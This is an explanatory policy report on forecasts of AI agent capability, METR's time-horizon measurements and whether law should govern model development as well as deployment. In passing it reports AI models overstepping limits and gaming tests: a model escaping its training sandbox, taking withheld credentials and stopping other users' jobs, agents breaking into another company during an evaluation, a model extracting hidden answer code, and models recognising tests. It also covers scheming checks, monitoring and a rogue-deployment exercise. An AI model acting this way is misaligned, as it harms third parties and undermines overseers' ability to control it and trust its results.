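# When AI agents will reach dangerous capability, and whether law should govern their development as well as their deployment

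## Agents, the stages of a model's life, and what regulating development can mean

An AI agent is software that pursues a goal over many steps with little human direction, using tools such as a web browser or a computer terminal. Most current agents run on a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text. The companies that make the most capable general models, known as frontier models, sell agents that write software, do research and run errands on a computer. These companies also use agents in their own research, often before anyone outside the company can use them.

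Governments have begun to write laws for AI agents. The tasks that agents can finish are getting longer, and legislators have to decide how far measurements and forecasts of that growth should determine when and how they regulate. They also have to decide whether the law should cover development, meaning everything a company does with a model before release (training, testing, storing it and using it internally), or only release to outsiders and later deployment in products and services. Each decision limits the options for the other, for reasons that depend on how agents work and on what happens to a model before the public hears of it.

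### From chatbot to agent

In an example from *Sapien* (2026), a paper on controlling what agents may do, a user types a request to make the bank transfer she described in an email to Alice. A chatbot could explain how to make a transfer, but she would have to make it herself. An agent has tools, which are functions that fetch information or change something in the world, and a harness, the control program that connects the tools to the model.

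The harness might start by passing the user's one-sentence request to the model. The model outputs a tool call to search the sent mail for messages to Alice. The harness runs the search and adds the result to the text that the model receives next. That text now contains the amount and the account number, so the model next outputs a call to the bank's transfer function. The harness executes the call, the bank confirms the transfer, and the model's last output marks the task as complete.

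*How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 agent tools, points out that how much an agent does alone depends more on its configuration than on its tools. Voice assistants such as Siri ask for human input at most steps, while a coding agent can work through many steps from a single prompt. In the bank example, a rule in the harness could hold every transfer until the user approves it. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, treats agency as a matter of degree. It increases with the complexity of a system's goals and surroundings, how independently the system plans and adapts, and how directly it acts. A program that carries out a computer intrusion is therefore more of an agent than a chatbot that advises a human hacker.

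The distinction between a model and a system matters to legislators. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components. The same model can be built into a carefully designed system or a recklessly designed one, so a law about models will cover different conduct from a law about systems.

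### One model from training to release

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos Preview describes the months before release in unusual detail. It is the company's own account, and outsiders can check only parts of it.

Work on such a model starts with pre-training, in which the developer feeds it billions or trillions of examples. According to Bengio and colleagues, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Mythos Preview was pre-trained on a mix of public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. Pre-training produces a set of numbers called weights, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. Theft is therefore a danger from this point on, well before there is a product.

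The next stage is post-training. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and an automatic or human grader rewards good results and penalises bad ones. When the tasks involve code and tools, the model is already acting as an agent, inside a training environment that should be closed off. Anthropic found that in about one training episode in 10,000, Mythos Preview got around that environment's network restrictions and downloaded data from the internet that gave it a shortcut to the assigned task. In every case the company observed, the model used the access only for its task, but it had breached containment before it had any users.

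Developers test capabilities throughout training, on successive snapshots of the model and sometimes on a version without safeguards. Anthropic also gave Mythos Preview to outside groups, including government organisations, to test for dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control. Tests can miss things, partly because a model may recognise them. Anthropic found internal signs that the model was treating the situation as a possible test in about 29% of the transcripts from its main behavioural tests, so good behaviour in those tests is weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. A test can also do damage, as when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026.

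Internal use, which many sources call internal deployment, began on 24 February 2026. With earlier models, Anthropic had let staff start as soon as a snapshot looked ready on the tests run during training. This time it kept the model out of its internal agent tools for 24 hours while a team ran about a dozen quick assessments, then allowed its use. The assessments did not reveal the worst problems. Over the next weeks, Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents. Early versions of the model obtained credentials that staff had deliberately withheld, and one, told to stop a single evaluation job, stopped similar jobs belonging to every user. Anthropic attributes the incidents to reckless attempts to finish assigned tasks and has found no sign of a hidden goal. It also concedes that it did not know the level of risk when it began using the model.

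By 7 April, six weeks after internal use began, Anthropic had opened the model to a limited set of partners that maintain important software, for defensive security work only. It chose not to make the model generally available. Some outside pilot users had already tried earlier versions. A statute would have to address this, because if it defines release as access for anyone outside the company, access for a pilot user or an external tester may already count.

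Most models then enter a further stage, in which other firms build products on them. A retailer's customer-service chatbot, for example, may run on a model that the retailer did not train and cannot inspect. More people gain access to the model along the way, and a law could hold more parties responsible.

| Stage | Who has access | What could go wrong | Who could be answerable |
|---|---|---|---|
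| Pre-training | A few staff; the owner of any rented data centre | Theft of the weights | The developer; the data-centre owner for its own security |
| Reinforcement learning | Research staff | An agent acting outside its training environment | The developer |
| Capability testing | Staff and chosen outside testers | Missed dangers; damage to third parties during a test | The developer; an outside tester for its own conduct |
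| Internal use | Employees and other AI systems in the company | Leaks, damage to internal systems, misuse by an insider | The developer and its executives |
| Release | Partners or customers; anyone at all if the weights are downloadable | Misuse by outsiders | The developer; the person who misuses the model |
| Deployment | Firms that build on the model, and their customers | Costly errors made on a user's behalf | The developer, the deploying firm and the user |

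Before a model is released, a regulator has little doubt about whom to hold responsible but few ways to find out what happened. Kwon and Casper (2026) observe in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that user reports, press coverage and independent research provide information about a released model, while outsiders learn about a model in internal use only what the company chooses to disclose. A model in internal use also often has fewer safeguards and wider permissions, including access to the company's own code.

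The stages also overlap. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* warns in a 2026 companion report that the properties that make an agent risky are not confined to one stage, and that testing before deployment is a poor guide to how an agent behaves in operation. A company may go from experimenting with a model to relying on it daily without any distinct moment that a statute could specify.

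### Rules for development, from light to heavy

"Regulating development" can mean anything from requiring companies to publish a safety plan to banning development. The lightest duty is the safety plan, which sets out how a company assesses severe risks and what it will do about them. This duty can extend to models that only staff use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers disclose such a model's capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance. A plan costs little to write, but on its own it leaves the regulator relying on the company's word.

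A duty to report incidents gives regulators more information. According to Kwon and Casper, state laws set the deadline at 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, or 24 hours in either state when someone's life is in imminent danger. They object that such a report describes a failure but not the ordinary operations that led up to it.

Security requirements go further because they dictate how the company works. They can cover the weights, through access controls and checks on insiders, and the training environment, through isolation from the internet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how, after the Hugging Face attack, the company put stronger barriers around any work that runs model-generated code and extended automated monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its stronger models use tools. The company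 estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computation being monitored, and says that the security work delayed its research. No law required these measures, and one that did would impose similar computing demands and delays on every company it covered, including those whose models pose less danger.

Regulation could also require testing before internal use, which Anthropic does voluntarily in its 24-hour review. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) recommends that companies check at this stage for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that the developer did not intend. The Mythos Preview case supports such testing but also shows its limit, since a day of tests did not reproduce the long working sessions in which the trouble arose.

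An outside audit lets someone other than the developer look inside the company. Wiblin's *Landmark new METR report* describes a tester who spent three weeks inside Anthropic working out how a malicious model might start a rogue operation there. The exercise was part of a project by METR, a research organisation best known for measuring how long a task AI agents can complete. Anthropic agreed to the exercise, but a statutory auditor would not need the company's consent. The United States already regulates nuclear power this way, stationing federal inspectors at the plants.

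Requiring permission to train would shift the burden to developers, since no run above a certain size could start until a regulator approved it. In *Why we should regulate AI before development*, the Centre for Future Generations asks governments to define which systems are too risky to build and to demand safety guarantees before work on the others begins. Evidence would be limited because the model does not exist when a company applies, so the regulator would have to judge from smaller models, the planned computation and the applicant's security.

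The strictest measure is a halt to training, whether for one company or for all. In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. So a developer can pause training and resume it. A compulsory halt would still need a legal trigger, an authority to order it, a way to detect a company that kept training, and a condition for ending it.

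### Rules for deployment

The main alternatives apply once people are using the model. A law can place duties on users, for instance by forbidding certain uses or requiring a person to approve certain actions. Product liability makes a manufacturer or seller pay for harm that a defective product causes. Sector regulators, such as those for banking or medicine, can apply their existing rules to agents in their field.

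If the agent in the earlier example sends the money to the wrong account, all three could apply. The user may have ignored a duty to check the payment, a court may find the agent defective, and the banking regulator may have required a confirmation step that the bank left out. This approach is attractive because it deals with known harms and relies largely on existing institutions. CSET lists several unsettled questions, including whether the law can attribute a state of mind to an agent, how industry standards should bear on negligence, and how far the rules for human agents and their principals apply to AI agents.

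Deployment rules fit training and internal use badly, because at those stages there is no product, no customer and no regulated sector. A developer whose unreleased agent breaks into a stranger's computers may still be sued for negligence or prosecuted, but only after the damage is done and only if someone traces it to the developer.

### Which models a rule covers

Few people want to apply the heavier measures to every model, so a law must specify which models they cover. A compute threshold does this by the number of operations used in training. Kwon and Casper use a system of 10^26 operations as their example when they discuss a proposed federal law. A regulator might prefer a compute threshold because the company can calculate the figure before training starts and an inspector can verify it afterwards. But training computation is only loosely related to danger. Developers now get much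 of their improvement from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used. Bengio and colleagues also describe how a small model can acquire much of a larger one's ability by training on its outputs, in one reported case for about $10,000 in fine-tuning costs.

A capability threshold is set at a measured ability. One example is OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model reaches it if, without human intervention, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems and build working attacks on them, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. A regulator might prefer this kind of threshold because it is tied directly to the danger. But someone has to test a model that already exists, and testing takes time. OpenAI determined on 7 August 2026 that its model Astra might be at the Critical level,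 but did not conclude that it was until 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026). A regulator can therefore use a capability threshold to decide what happens to a model midway through development, but not to decide in advance whether a training run should begin.

### Why scope and timing are linked

A rule on release applies later in a model's life than a rule on training. With Mythos Preview, a legal duty to test before general release would not have applied even in April, because there was no general release. A duty to test before release to partners would have applied by 7 April, and a duty to test before internal use by 24 February. A rule on training would have had to be in force at least weeks or months before that, because pre-training takes that long. Legislators who share a forecast of when agents will become dangerous should therefore set themselves different deadlines depending on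 which stage they mean to regulate.

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) argues that testing before release does nothing to catch a model that misbehaves during training or internal use. That period, which release rules don't cover, may grow. Stix and colleagues expect companies to keep some of their best systems internal, possibly for as long as those systems are in service, in which case a release rule would never apply to them. This is a prediction about commercial incentives, made before most of the events above. The restricted release of Mythos Preview fits it only in part, because the company withheld the model from the public but gave outsiders access.

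Regulating earlier also has a drawback. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early can entrench measures that do not work and waiting for proof can leave society exposed. The dilemma is harder for development than for deployment, because a regulator deciding on a training run has no finished model to examine and must rely mostly on forecasts. The quality of the decision then depends heavily on the quality of those forecasts.

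## METR's measurements of how long a task AI agents can complete

Many forecasts of when AI agents will become dangerous start from one series of measurements, published by METR. The series tracks the time horizon, which is the length of task an agent can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The unit appeals to legislators because anyone can picture an hour's work or a month's, but it is easy to misread without knowing how METR calculates it.

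### How METR obtains a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One task is to identify the shell script among four files, which takes a person three seconds. Another is to write a program that converts data from one format to another (56 minutes), and a much harder one is to write a faster version of a tool that tests trading strategies (eight hours). A computer can score every task.

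METR first paid skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks against the clock. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, a kind of average that one very slow attempt distorts less than it would the ordinary average. Where nobody attempted a task or nobody finished it, a researcher estimated the length. METR then runs an agent on the same tasks, several times each, and marks every run as a pass or a fail against a standard based on human performance. Finally it fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the agent's results:

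success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, and h and β are the values that best fit the curve to a given agent's results. When t equals h, the success rate is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

Suppose an agent makes 20 attempts at each of five tasks, with these invented results:

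| Time the task takes a person | Successes in 20 attempts | Success rate on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 19 | 94% |
| 15 minutes | 16 | 80% |
| 1 hour | 10 | 50% |
| 4 hours | 4 | 20% |
| 16 hours | 1 | 6% |

A curve with h = 1 hour and β = 1 fits these results almost exactly. The agent's 50% horizon is therefore one hour and its 80% horizon is 15 minutes. An agent with the same h but a β of 2 would have an 80% horizon of 30 minutes, because its success rate would stay high for longer and then drop faster.

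The hour in a one-hour horizon is the time a task takes people, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. The even odds of success at that length are an average across tasks, so an agent's odds on a particular one-hour task may be higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page with its current figures, gives the example of GPT-5 on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

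The measured length of a task also depends on who is timed. METR's professionals start each task without prior context, like a new hire. When Kwa and colleagues compared contractors with the regular maintainers of METR's own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix the same problems, and the agents' results matched the contractors' times. On that evidence, an eight-hour horizon could correspond to between half an hour and an hour and a half of work by someone who knows the project.

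### The series from GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview

In January 2026, METR enlarged the set to 228 tasks, named the new version Time Horizon 1.1, and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models (METR, 2026). It has since added newer models. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 in the table comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Before or after the March 2026 correction |
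|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | Before |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes | Before |
| GPT-5 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes | Before |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes | Before |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours | After |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | at least 16 hours | Beyond the reliable range | After |

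The correction removed a penalty in METR's curve-fitting software that had made every curve slightly too shallow (METR, 2026). For a strong model, a shallower curve crosses the 50% line at a longer task, so the penalty had inflated the horizon. The correction lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20% and changed those for early models less.

The choice of tasks had a larger effect. With the enlarged set, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214 and that of a late-2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, although neither model had changed.

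On 20 November 2026, METR published its next round of measurements, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which covers public models' ability to do work relevant to AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, the new tasks include much longer and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but the models did worse on work that calls for judgment. They designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A likely reason is that reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer.

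METR's series covers public models, which are not always the strongest. Earlier in November, METR reported on an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the company had finished training three unreleased models between July and October. Scores on Anthropic's own capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. These scores can't be converted into hours of work. Still, a regulator overseeing internal use would be dealing with models that the public series had not yet measured.

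### Doubling times, and what they imply over two years

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon doubled every 207 days between 2019 and early 2025, with an interval of 166 to 240 days. In January 2026, METR calculated a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. In a May 2026 post, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) used METR's 80% horizons to calculate a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024, or 4 months with Mythos Preview included.

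The table carries a 16-hour horizon forward for two years at each of these rates. A working month is 167 hours.

| Doubling time | Data behind it | Horizon after two years | In working months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 207 days | Models from 2019 to early 2025 | 184 hours | 1.1 |
| 131 days | Models since 2023 | 760 hours | 4.6 |
| 4.2 months | 80% horizons since late 2024 | 840 hours | 5 |
| 4 months | The same, with Mythos Preview | 1,020 hours | 6 |
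| 89 days | Models since 2024 | 4,700 hours | 28 |

The highest result is about 25 times the lowest. The 89-day figure deserves the least weight because it covers a short period and predates the correction that lowered the newest models' horizons. The 131-day figure also predates the correction, but it agrees with AISI's later calculation. Roughly four months is therefore the best estimate of the recent doubling time, and seven months is a reasonable slower estimate if progress returns to its longer-run average.

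An error in the doubling time usually shifts a forecast date more than an error in the horizon itself. Going from 16 hours to a working month takes 3.4 doublings, which is 23 months at the slowest rate in the table and 10 at the fastest. If the true starting point were 8 hours instead of 16, the date would be only one doubling later, or three to seven months.

The doubling time is also more robust than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, whereas a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The analysis could not test whether METR timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, a bias that could change the doubling time as well.

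A doubling in task length may not represent the same amount of progress for short tasks as for long ones. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical reanalysis of METR's public data, concludes that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Part of the rapid growth after GPT-4 may therefore reflect progress through the easier range. This cannot explain the later growth from one hour to about twelve in roughly a year, which was in the harder range.

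### Where the measurement fails

The main weakness is a shortage of long tasks. Of the 228 tasks, 31 take a person eight hours or more, and METR has timed people on only five of those. None takes more than 30 hours. When the strongest agents pass nearly all the tasks, METR can no longer measure the task length at which their success rate falls to one half, and its estimate depends on assumptions about how success declines as tasks get longer. METR (2026) acknowledged in a February progress report that the tasks behind its original estimates mostly took contractors eight hours or less.

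METR's checks on Claude Opus 4.6 show how easily a figure near the limit can shift. Leaving out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public cuts the model's horizon from about 12 hours to just over 7, mainly because the model did very well on a handful of machine-learning tasks among them. METR also altered the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this only improved the model's scores, the horizon fell to 9 hours, because the fitted curve became steeper once the few failures on easy tasks were removed.

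The measurements of how long people take on the tasks add further error. METR calculates that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that correcting for this noise might lower the Opus 4.6 figure by 25% to 40%. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for people's failed attempts would instead raise horizons by 28% to 47%. Because these corrections go in opposite directions, a regulator cannot apply a standard discount to the published number. In a January 2026 note for METR, one of the 2025 paper's main authors warned that many people overstate how precise the measurements are.

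Cheating caused a different kind of failure in June 2026, when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model exploited flaws in the test environment more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same agent setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
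|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which makes sense if the aim is to measure honest work. But an agent that cheats may also have been able to solve the task properly, and finding the exploit is itself a skill that matters for security. Leaving those runs out removes all the data for several of the long tasks, which is why the middle interval is so wide. METR considered none of the three values robust. It relied partly on other test scores, supplied by OpenAI, to judge that the model was not far beyond its rivals.

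The length of the horizon also depends on the success rate used. In the 2025 paper, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. METR's March figures imply a wider gap for Opus 4.6, with an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, a tenth of the 50% value. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, which would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

The success rate that matters depends on the harm. An agent that succeeds half the time, or less, may be enough for a criminal who can repeat a failed attack. A bank that lets an agent move its customers' money needs one that succeeds far more than 80% of the time. Regulators trying to prevent misuse should therefore use the longer horizons measured at lower success rates, while a consumer regulator would find that even the 80% horizon overstates how long a task an agent can complete reliably enough.

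The tasks are also tidier than most work because they are self-contained and rarely involve other agents, scarce resources or mistakes that are hard to undo. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness" and found that models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but improved at a similar pace on both. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the tasks are contrived and that METR timed a small, biased sample of people. He concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers or threaten lives.

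That conclusion goes too far. Both flaws distort the time horizons, but a distortion that stays constant does not change the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues also found exponential growth on SWE-bench Verified, a set of problems from real open-source software, with a doubling time of around 70 days. That pace may be overstated, because the benchmark's time estimates probably make the weaker models look worse than they were.

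Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* raises a more serious objection, since it concerns the rate of growth. In OpenAI's data on real research tasks inside the company, the length of task its agents could complete with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Four months at one company is a short record, but if the pattern lasts, METR's doubling time overstates progress on the work that would let AI systems speed up AI research. The pattern would matter less for computer intrusion, where an agent can usually tell at once whether an attack has worked.

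### The UK's separate series for cyberattacks

AISI applies METR's general method to its own cybersecurity tasks, in which an agent must find and exploit weaknesses in a target system. It timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the others. It limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the small chunks of text a model reads and writes. AISI reports an 80% horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

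In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI agents can complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, based on models since late 2024. Leaving out any one model kept the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded both trends, and AISI could not tell whether they were an exception or the start of a faster trend.

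AISI used different tasks and found a similar pace, which is useful support for METR's doubling time. But AISI's tests have the same ceiling as METR's. Only six of the tasks take eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, so the data do not show how long a task would have to be for it to fail. Without the token limit, agents succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon.

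AISI therefore also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that an agent has to attack in many steps. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. These networks had no active defenders and the agent started with access, so the results do not establish that it could break into a well-protected company. An earlier version of the model had done less well, so a regulator who tested a model only once, before its first use, could miss an ability that appeared in a later version.

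### What a regulator can use

AI agents can complete longer tasks every year, on two independent sets of tests. Over the past two years, the length has doubled about every four months on work that a computer can check. The rate on messier work is uncertain and may be much lower.

None of this yields a reliable date at which a particular harm becomes possible. A regulator would also need to know how long a task an agent must be able to complete to cause that harm, and nobody has measured this. Kwa and colleagues extrapolated to tasks of one working month because they could not rule out that an agent at that level could cause catastrophic harm. That makes the milestone worth watching, but agents could do serious damage well before it or do none for some time after. AISI says its evidence cannot establish when AI will reach any given capability threshold, or how well the results carry over to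 defended systems.

A time horizon would also make a poor legal trigger. If a statute required safeguards for models with time horizons above 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would fall below the threshold or far above it depending on how the evaluator scored cheating. Some recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, also have no figure in METR's tracker. METR needs at least one to two weeks for an evaluation, and it warns against treating its chart as a complete record of the most capable models.

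The doubling time is more useful for judging how quickly a rule will become outdated. If a year passes between drafting a bill and the day its duties apply, the horizon will have grown more than threefold at a doubling time of 207 days, about eightfold at four months, and about seventeenfold at 89 days. Even at the slowest of these rates, a test of agents' abilities written into a statute would probably be too easy by the time anyone had to pass it, so legislators would do better to let a regulator revise the tests.

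## Forecasts of agent capability and the date to start legislating

A legislator who knows how quickly agents are improving can judge how soon a rule will be out of date. To decide when to start drafting, she also needs an estimate of when agents will have the ability that worries her. METR's chart does not provide one, but forecasters do. Their dates for AI that matches or replaces skilled people range from 2027 to 2050, partly because they disagree about the pace of progress and partly because they are predicting different events.

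### What each forecast predicts

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a dated story of how AI might develop, in which AI systems take over coding at a fictional company and reach superintelligence within 2027. Its *Takeoff Forecast* defines the first milestones. A superhuman coder can do the best human coder's job on AI research tasks, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. A superhuman AI researcher can do the same for the best human researcher's job. The year in the title was never the whole group's best guess. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, co-author Eli Lifland said that when they began writing, the timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median, the date by which he thought the event was as likely as not to have happened. Lifland's own median for the superhuman coder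 was 2030.

The group now forecasts a slightly weaker milestone, the automated coder, which arrives when a leading AI company would rather dismiss all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028. AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026) reported that Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030.

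Those dates relied on METR's time horizons. By August the forecasters wanted something better, because nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would have, as Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, conceded. Their preferred measure is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. They assume that the uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate, which gives a simple formula:

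months to go = doubling time × log₂((uplift of an automated coder − 1) / (uplift today − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 today, an uplift of 20 for an automated coder, and a doubling time of five months for uplift minus 1. That quantity must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder around May 2028. These inputs are uncertain. Surveys of Anthropic's staff imply a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which would move the date up to November 2027. If today's uplift were only 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest plausible value, the date would move back to spring 2030.

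Extrapolating company revenue and METR's horizons gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. But the same three people chose the inputs for all three methods, and the AI Futures Project acknowledges that they may have leaned towards their existing views without noticing. A reader objected in a comment on the post that making engineers faster is different from being able to work without them.

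The next revision was much larger. On 5 November 2026 METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on an investigation inside the company. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast was plausible, and guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Five days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) said they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Their extrapolations put the superhuman researcher between February 2027 and mid-2028. Lifland's median had been about 2030, according to thezvi's commentary on the new forecasts, *Quickly,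 There’s No Time*.

Outsiders cannot check most of the evidence behind this revision. Anthropic redacted the majority of what METR found most informative, and METR warned that much of the redacted material could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement carried in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. A sceptic quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) replied that the report "is missing too much". Even thezvi, who thinks progress is dangerously fast, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

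Naam gives a more specific reason for doubt. He calculates that AI agents succeed 80% of the time only on research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, while benchmark scores imply the same success rate on tasks 33 and 41 times as long. If the gap stayed at a factor of 33 and the length of tasks agents can complete doubled every four months, their performance on real work would reach today's benchmark level in about 20 months, and the forecast dates would be too early by less than two years. Naam believes the gap is widening, in which case the error could be much larger. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration at Anthropic.

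A panel convened by the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and people with strong forecasting records, is far more cautious. Its median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) is 2050. That date assumes AGI arrives before 2100, so the unconditional median would be later. The panel also sets a demanding standard for AGI. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean article on whether such forecasts can be scored, describes it as outperforming a top-10% expert at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. Lee contrasts this with the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026*, which predicts "AGI 2027" without defining the term.

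| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated coder | Median mid-2028 |
| Lifland, April 2026 | Automated coder | Median mid-2030 |
| Halstead, August 2026 | Automated coder | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
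| Forecasting Research Institute panel, spring 2026 | AGI, with limits on quality and cost | Median 2050, if before 2100 |
| Benaich, October 2026 | AGI, undefined | 2027 |

Inc. Russia reports that Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, also raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65% after a run of AI-assisted results in mathematics and physics in late November. Independent experts have yet to check many of those results.

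For a legislator, the definitions matter at least as much as the dates. An automated coder or a superhuman AI researcher would appear inside an AI company and first change how that company develops its next model, possibly before any customer had used it. Forecasts of these systems therefore bear on rules for training and internal use. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition includes a cost limit, so it comes closer to describing when employers could replace staff, which is a question about deployment. Citing 2050 to show that internal research needs no oversight yet, or 2027 to demand urgent rules for office software, means using the wrong forecast.

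### How earlier forecasts turned out

The AI Futures Project has graded its AI 2027 scenario twice. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, was 74.5% in mid-2025, against a predicted 85%. OpenAI reached a $500 billion valuation about four months later than predicted, but its revenue of about $20 billion a year slightly exceeded the predicted $18 billion. By August 2026 the group put the overall pace at 70% to 90%. It calculated that at 75%, the scenario's full automation of coding would arrive in mid-2027.

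AI's contribution to AI research had been one of the measures on which reality lagged furthest behind the scenario, but Lifland and colleagues calculate from METR's November estimate that it was by then five months ahead. They take the estimate to mean that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Their own August model had badly underestimated this. Even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had also expected less, a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 during 2026.

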